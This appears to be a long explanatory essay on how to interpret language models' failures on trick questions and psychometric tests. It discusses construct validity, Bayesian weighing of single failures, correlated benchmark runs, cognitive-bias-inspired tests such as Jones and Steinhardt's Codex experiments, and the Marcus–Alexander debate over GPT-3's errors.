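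The items grouped together as the theory predicts. The loadings ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 for GPT-4o and from 0.78 to 0.93 for people. Only one loading, for Llama 2, fell below the usual minimum of 0.50. The table shows how strongly usefulness and ease of use predicted the intention to buy, and how much of the variation in intention they explained together.

| | Usefulness | Ease of use | Variation explained (%) |
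|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 37.3 |
| Llama 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 18.4 |

Ease of use mattered most in people's answers, but usefulness mattered most in the answers of all four models. Li, Lin and colleagues still count the results as agreement because every relationship is positive and statistically significant. A shop that relied on the models to decide what to improve would have wrongly put usefulness ahead of ease of use.

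The high loadings may also come from the procedure. To get varied answers, the researchers gave each model a random answer to one random question, then had it answer the others with all the earlier answers in view. If a model keeps its answers consistent with the earlier ones, the items will correlate whatever they measure. Lin warns about this kind of consistency in general.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of three models, which tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. This shifted scores by up to 1.5 points, and the models' answers lacked the five-trait structure found in humans. Yet they sometimes scored well on the usual measure of consistency, so that measure can mislead. The 2026 paper presents a questionnaire made for language models, but the models' descriptions of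 themselves still did not match their behaviour, so designing a test for machines does not guarantee that it is valid either.

When a human questionnaire fails on a model, the format may be at fault, and the model may still have some stable tendency worth measuring. Lin describes a study in which models showed more coherent personality traits when responding to detailed scenarios than to abstract statements about themselves. In another study, a word-association test predicted the emotional tone of text that models later wrote, with correlations above 0.85.

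### Looking for abilities in benchmark scores

Another approach is to start with the test scores of many models and ask which abilities would explain them. In a master's thesis at Oxford, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) did this with 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, which covered topics such as logic, sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

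If a group of tests measures a particular ability, scores on those tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with scores on unrelated tests. Kearns found substantial correlation but less evidence of distinct groups. The average correlation between two sets of questions was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part that could be predicted from a model's size.

In a standard statistical model of the kind psychologists use on human test scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Earlier researchers had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns argues that this one largely reflects model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. Human testing does not have this complication, because people do not differ in scale by a factor of ten or a hundred, as models do in their number of parameters.

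Kearns's own statistical model treats size as a cause of ability and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. In this model, three main factors replace the dominant one, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, common-sense reasoning, and keeping track of several steps.

The evidence for his explanation is mixed. Using the S-shaped curve without adding size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the treatment of size. Size also explained only about 47% of the variation in that factor, so something else may explain the rest. His model predicted scores on left-out tests better than a rival method in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

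The thesis compares models only with each other, so it can't show whether any of these tests measures the same thing in people. It does give researchers a reason to be cautious about trick questions. If models that do well on the CRT also do well on semantic illusions, one ability to resist lures may explain both scores, or both may rise with size and training. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether the scores still correlate among models of similar size and general strength.

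### Human concepts as a starting point

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop constructs specific to AI, but allow that some may overlap with human ones. Lin thinks research can begin with human concepts if it adapts them. Conscientiousness in a model could mean following instructions carefully and organising answers systematically, though it can't mean self-discipline. Lin would name the measure after the behaviour by default, and use the human word alone only once researchers had shown equivalence. By that rule, researchers would report a model's CRT result as a "lure rate on new arithmetic questions" rather than as its "cognitive reflection".

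The choice of name matters because people tend to assume that things with the same name are the same, which psychologists call the jingle fallacy. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means in AI, or on whether it is a core property of these systems. Some of the organisers have begun a shared dictionary of AI constructs. They also warn of the jangle fallacy, the opposite mistake of treating two related things as different because they have different names. Someone who refuses to call anything a machine does "reasoning", whatever it can do, may be making that mistake.

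Constructs in human psychology did not start out with firm definitions either. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which psychologists proposed in 1974 as distinct from short-term memory. It took decades of experiments to establish that the two are connected but separate. Some of this work should go faster with language models, because researchers can change a model's training data or internal parts and repeat the test without the model remembering the first attempt.

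## How to weigh trick-question results when judging capability

People draw different conclusions when a model's answer is to walk to the car wash. Some conclude that the model cannot reason about everyday situations. Others conclude that nobody should rely on it, that it only matches patterns, or that larger models of the same kind will fail too. The wrong answer is fair evidence for some of these claims but almost no evidence for others.

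### What one wrong answer can support

One clear success shows that a system can do something, provided luck or memory doesn't explain it. A system that produces a valid proof of a new theorem can prove at least some new theorems, however many failed attempts came before. No single failure can show that a system lacks an ability, and even repeated failures can mislead. With no instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car-wash question 20 times out of 20, but with Jo's fullest instructions it answered correctly every time.

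Failures matter much more to a claim that a system is reliable. One wrong answer refutes the claim that it never fails, but doesn't show how often it fails. A system that fails on its only attempt could plausibly have a true failure rate anywhere from 3% to 100%. To narrow that range, researchers need to test it on more questions like the ones users will ask.

A wrong answer helps show how a system works only when rival explanations predict different wrong answers. In the altered widget problem, an answer of 100 minutes suggests the usual human mistake and 5 minutes suggests the memorised solution, but 73 minutes would support neither.

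A failure is likely to recur in later models if they share its cause. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) separate fundamental failures from those confined to one kind of task and those that come and go with small changes of wording. They class cognitive biases as fundamental because they trace them to the models' architecture and training. But a failure that comes from training can disappear when the training changes. When OpenAI trained davinci-003 further to make ChatGPT-3.5, the share of lure answers to new CRT questions fell from 80% to 15%, so it would have been wrong to attribute those errors to the basic design.

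### How far one failure should change an opinion

A failure is strong evidence of inability only if systems without the ability fail much more often than systems with it. In terms of odds:

odds of inability after = odds before × P(fails | unable) / P(fails | able)

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that an observer starts with even odds, and that a system without the ability gets the car-wash question wrong 90% of the time. For a system with the ability, take 28.5%, the share of people in the poll who chose to walk. One failure then gives:

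0.90 / 0.285 ≈ 3.16
3.16 / (1 + 3.16) ≈ 0.76

The observer should now think it 76% likely that the system lacks the ability. But this calculation assumes that able models slip as often as people do. They may have their own reasons for failing, such as a strong habit of recommending a walk for any short distance. If able models err 80% of the time, the result is:

0.90 / 0.80 ≈ 1.13
1.13 / (1 + 1.13) ≈ 0.53

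The model's answer and the human error rate are the same in both cases. The only difference is the assumed error rate of models that have the ability, which no experiment on people can measure. Researchers can estimate it by counting how often models that have shown the ability in other ways get the question wrong.

If able models usually fail a question, a right answer is more informative than a wrong one. In the second set of numbers, able models succeed 20% of the time and unable ones 10%, so one success raises the probability that a model is able from 50% to 67%. This inference holds only while the question is new, because a model that has memorised the answer will get it right even if it lacks the ability.

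The starting odds also matter. Someone who has seen a model handle many everyday problems might put the chance that it lacks the ability at 5%. One failure raises this to 14% on the first set of numbers and to just under 6% on the second.

### Ten answers to one question

Asking the same question again may not strengthen the evidence. If every system either always fails this wording or never does, the first failure determines the next nine answers, and the odds stay at 3.16 to 1 after ten failures. If the ten failures were instead independent pieces of evidence, the observer would multiply by 3.16 ten times and reach odds of nearly 100,000 to 1.

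Real models are closer to the second case. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, tested eight models on 100 questions, in 20 groups of five that each use one kind of trap. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking mode on did best, with 80.3% of its answers right. It got 74% of the questions right on every run. Tang writes of ten runs per question, but the tables count 300 answers to 100 questions, which makes three. If every answer had been an independent draw with an 80.3% chance of success, the model would have got far fewer questions right every time:

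0.803³ ≈ 0.52 for three runs
0.803¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 for ten runs

The other 26 questions produced only 19 right answers out of 78. The model therefore got most questions right every time and was usually wrong on the rest. Statisticians allow for this with the correlation ρ between two answers to the same question:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Tang's counts imply that ρ is between about 0.60 and 0.79. Ten runs of one question therefore provide only as much information about the model's score on questions of this kind as 1.2 to 1.6 separate questions would. They are more useful for estimating how often the model fails that exact wording.

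Some of Tang's findings are also weaker than they look because the groups of questions are small. Thinking mode lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 20 percentage points on questions about the scope of a word, and Tang attributes such drops to overthinking. But that group had only five questions, each run three times, so the drop amounts to three answers out of 15. Tang also calls the questions trivially easy for people but didn't test any people. One question asks whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street, and Tang writes that every human immediately sees the answer. More than a quarter of the people in the car-wash poll missed a nearly identical question.

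Testing more models does not produce independent evidence either. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same 255 puzzles from a website where hobbyists set riddles, ciphers and logic problems for one another. Among the puzzles that all nine models answered, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% overall, but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 had failed. When eight models miss a question, it may be because the question is hard or badly worded, so a ninth failure adds little evidence.

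Sharma and colleagues also ran two of the models twice on 215 puzzles without changing the prompts. Average scores changed by at most 1.4 points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles went from right to wrong, and between 9 and 13 went from wrong to right.

### Human mistakes as a guide to where models fail

Even if human error rates can't show how much a model's failure means, human experiments can suggest where to look for failures. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) used four human biases to guess how Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, would go wrong. One was the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are described as lives saved or as lives lost. Jones and Steinhardt reasoned that Codex might also respond to irrelevant features of a prompt, so they put an unrelated function in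 front of each of 164 programming problems. Codex solved 32.9% of the problems without the extra function and between 2.4% and 10.6% with it, depending on the function's last line. On average, Codex copied that line into its own answer 81% of the time.

Jones and Steinhardt also tested for attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. They asked Codex for functions with misleading names, such as "product_plus_2" for a function that should add its inputs. Codex wrote every function correctly without the names. When the names were included, less than 5% of its answers were correct, and between 52% and 80% did what the name suggested. Those matches are better evidence about why Codex failed than the low score is.

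The researchers used the same idea to find a more dangerous error. They asked Codex for code to delete only the files that use every software package named in the prompt. Codex was right on 90% of prompts that named one or two packages. When the prompt named three or more, at least 80% of its programs deleted files that they should have kept, such as any file that used just one of the packages.

Although the experiments were inspired by human biases, some of the errors were not very humanlike. Codex copied the last line of an unrelated function into its solution, which a programmer would be unlikely to do. Jones and Steinhardt suggest this may be because neighbouring functions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, often have similar endings. They also gave GPT-3 an experiment originally run on people, which tests whether a number in the question pulls estimates towards it. GPT-3's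 estimates did tend to move towards the number, but 41% of its answers were gibberish.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases and found every bias in at least some of the models. Since every bias turned up, it is unclear whether a list of human biases predicts model failures better than any other list of suspected weaknesses would.

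Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They chose six tasks on which thinking in words makes people do worse, and checked whether written reasoning also made models do worse. In one, people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules and judge whether a new string fits. In another, they try to recognise a face, which is harder after they have described it. These are GPT-4o's scores on five of the tasks, in percent. The figure for contradictions comes from one of three sets of questions, and the figure for apartments averages three levels of difficulty.

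| | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Recognising faces | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Spotting contradictions | 53.2 | 93.9 |
| Tilting cups of water | 38 | 40 |
| Choosing an apartment | 61 | 63 |

In the sixth task, GPT-4o had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. When it answered immediately, the model learned the whole list in about three passes. When it reasoned first, it took 12.5 passes on average and often had not finished after 15, the maximum allowed. Its accuracy levelled off at about 80%, the score it would get by following the predictive feature and ignoring the plates. Reasoning no longer hurt its performance once Liu and colleagues firmly told it to match the plates, so the model had already been able to do the task.

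The human results carried over to models for letter strings, faces and vehicles, but not consistently for the other three tasks. Liu and colleagues think this is because models and people have different limits. Models are trained on a great deal of formal logic, whereas the people in the contradiction experiment had no training in it. Models have no experience of handling cups, which may help people who imagine tilting one. Every fact about the apartments stays available to a model, while people saw 48 facts for four seconds each.

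These explanations are sensible, but they mean that a researcher can't predict a model's behavior from human results alone, and also has to judge which human limits the model shares. Liu and colleagues concede that the effect might have vanished simply because they changed the tasks to suit models.

The researchers showed that their way of choosing tasks was better than chance at finding cases where written reasoning lowered models' performance. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without written reasoning. No sample had a larger average drop than their own 50 results, and only 11 had at least as many drops. The test probably overstates the certainty, though, because it treats the 50 results as independent, when they came from only six tasks and different models' results on the same task are related.

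Longer deliberation was also associated with failure on questions about what other people believe or want. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports this result and finds that a moderate amount worked best. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the letter-string result, finds that reasoning cut implicit social bias by up to 91% in some settings. Reasoning helped in this case because it weakened an unwanted automatic response.

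Such results may have nothing to do with human psychology. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, because each extra step is another chance for error. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the model wrote more about sentences that people find hard to follow, which looks human, but it also commonly wrote around 1,000 tokens about the simple comparison sentences.

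### How GPT-3's failures aged

Critics have often used lists of failures to argue about what later models will be able to do, and some of those arguments can now be checked. In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published simple prompts that GPT-2 could not complete sensibly. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus called GPT-2 "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. One prompt described a thirsty person who has absentmindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued with the person drinking it, followed by "You are now dead."

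In June 2022, Scott Alexander tried some of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, he counted five to seven of nine GPT-2 failures as fixed, and four and a half of six GPT-3 failures. He concluded that the failures on Marcus's lists tend to last a year or two, but added that this did not prove Marcus wrong about what the models lacked.

Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning all their prompts, including those GPT-3 had originally answered correctly.

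| | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (157 tests) | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| 2022 (80 tests) | 50 | 40 | 10 |

With so few prompts, a rise of five points could easily be chance. Some answers also got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Davis and Marcus point out that Alexander retested only the failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. The problem is worse when a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, half of its recorded failures will look fixed on the next attempt, even if the model hasn't changed.

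The full set was not a fair sample either, because Davis and Marcus designed the prompts to be difficult and left out those that a game running on GPT-3 answered reasonably. They also marked strictly. They failed an answer that told a diner with no spoon to ask the waiter for one, because it then suggested a fork or a straw if there were no spoons. These figures can show change on hard prompts, but not how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use.

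In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that the real question was whether the general problem persisted, regardless of what happened to particular prompts. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to succeed. The bet could not have settled the dispute, since a determined questioner can find failures in almost anyone. Alexander asked a five-year-old the same questions as GPT-3, and the child got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%.

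Marcus and Alexander also disagreed about how strong Marcus's claim had been. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that Alexander had portrayed him as saying the failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Alexander's post now says Marcus thinks they "provide evidence" for this. That weaker claim is reasonable in principle, but it requires a reason to think the cause of the failures will persist. Marcus's reason was that the models had no internal model of the world and that more text would not give them one. A list of failed prompts can't show whether this was the cause or something that the next round of training will remove.

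GPT-4 later solved 15 of the problems that GPT-3 had failed, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. One reader suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on them, and another reworded a couple and found that it did just as well. Two rewordings are too few to rule out contamination. Still, GPT-3's failures were a poor guide to how GPT-4 would do on the same prompts.

Alexander also made testable forecasts. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible standard. To test this, researchers would need to choose a fixed set of questions in advance, keep it private, and give it to children and to each new model, rather than only retest published failures.

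### Puzzles beside proofs and programs

As of late 2026, AI systems have proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, and the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet they fail many puzzles. In October, GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of the puzzles that Sharma and colleagues set, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 47.8%. Of the 193 puzzles that all nine models completed, 17 were solved by none of them. Only three of those 17 were riddles, although riddles made up 75 of the 193. Many of the others hid information in how the setter presented them.

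Many of these puzzles are hard for people too. The study has no human scores, and the setters wrote for enthusiasts, so a score of 74.8% may be better than most people would manage. Sharma and colleagues say they have not established whether the scores reflect general reasoning ability or skill at puzzles.

Proofs and puzzle scores support different claims. A proof shows that a system can do something, but it may be the best of many attempts, chosen because it passed a check. A model writing software can also run its program, fix what breaks and try again. A trick question usually allows one answer and no check, so it comes closer to measuring how often the model goes wrong when nobody is looking for errors. A critic who concludes from a missed riddle that a model cannot reason has to explain how it writes working programs. But writing working programs doesn't guarantee that the model will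 notice when a request makes no sense, as the tests with impossible errands showed.

The best argument for adversarial questions, which people write to make a system fail, is that average scores hide important failures. You couldn't tell from Codex's score of 32.9% on ordinary programming problems that it would delete the wrong files once a request named three packages. An average also counts every wrong answer equally, even though code that deletes a customer's files does far more harm than code that won't run. And because attackers don't choose their requests at random, anyone defending a system against them needs to know its worst answers more than its typical ones.

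On the other hand, adversarial questions can badly mislead someone who wants to know how useful a system is. Suppose that ten of every 100,000 requests contain a trick that the model misses 90% of the time, and that it fails on 1% of the rest:

10 × 0.90 = 9 failures from the trick
99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 failures from everything else

In this invented example, a critic could fill a page with the nine failures, but fixing them would remove less than 1% of all failures. The developer should still fix them first if each one deleted someone's files and the others only wasted a minute. What to fix first depends on how often people make such requests and how much damage each failure does, and the trick question measures neither.

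Readers also need to know how many attempts it took to find a failure. A failure found on the third attempt suggests a much less reliable system than one found on the three-thousandth, but a screenshot of the failure doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Davis and Marcus published all of their prompts and GPT-3's answers, so anyone could see that GPT-3 had succeeded as often as it had failed.
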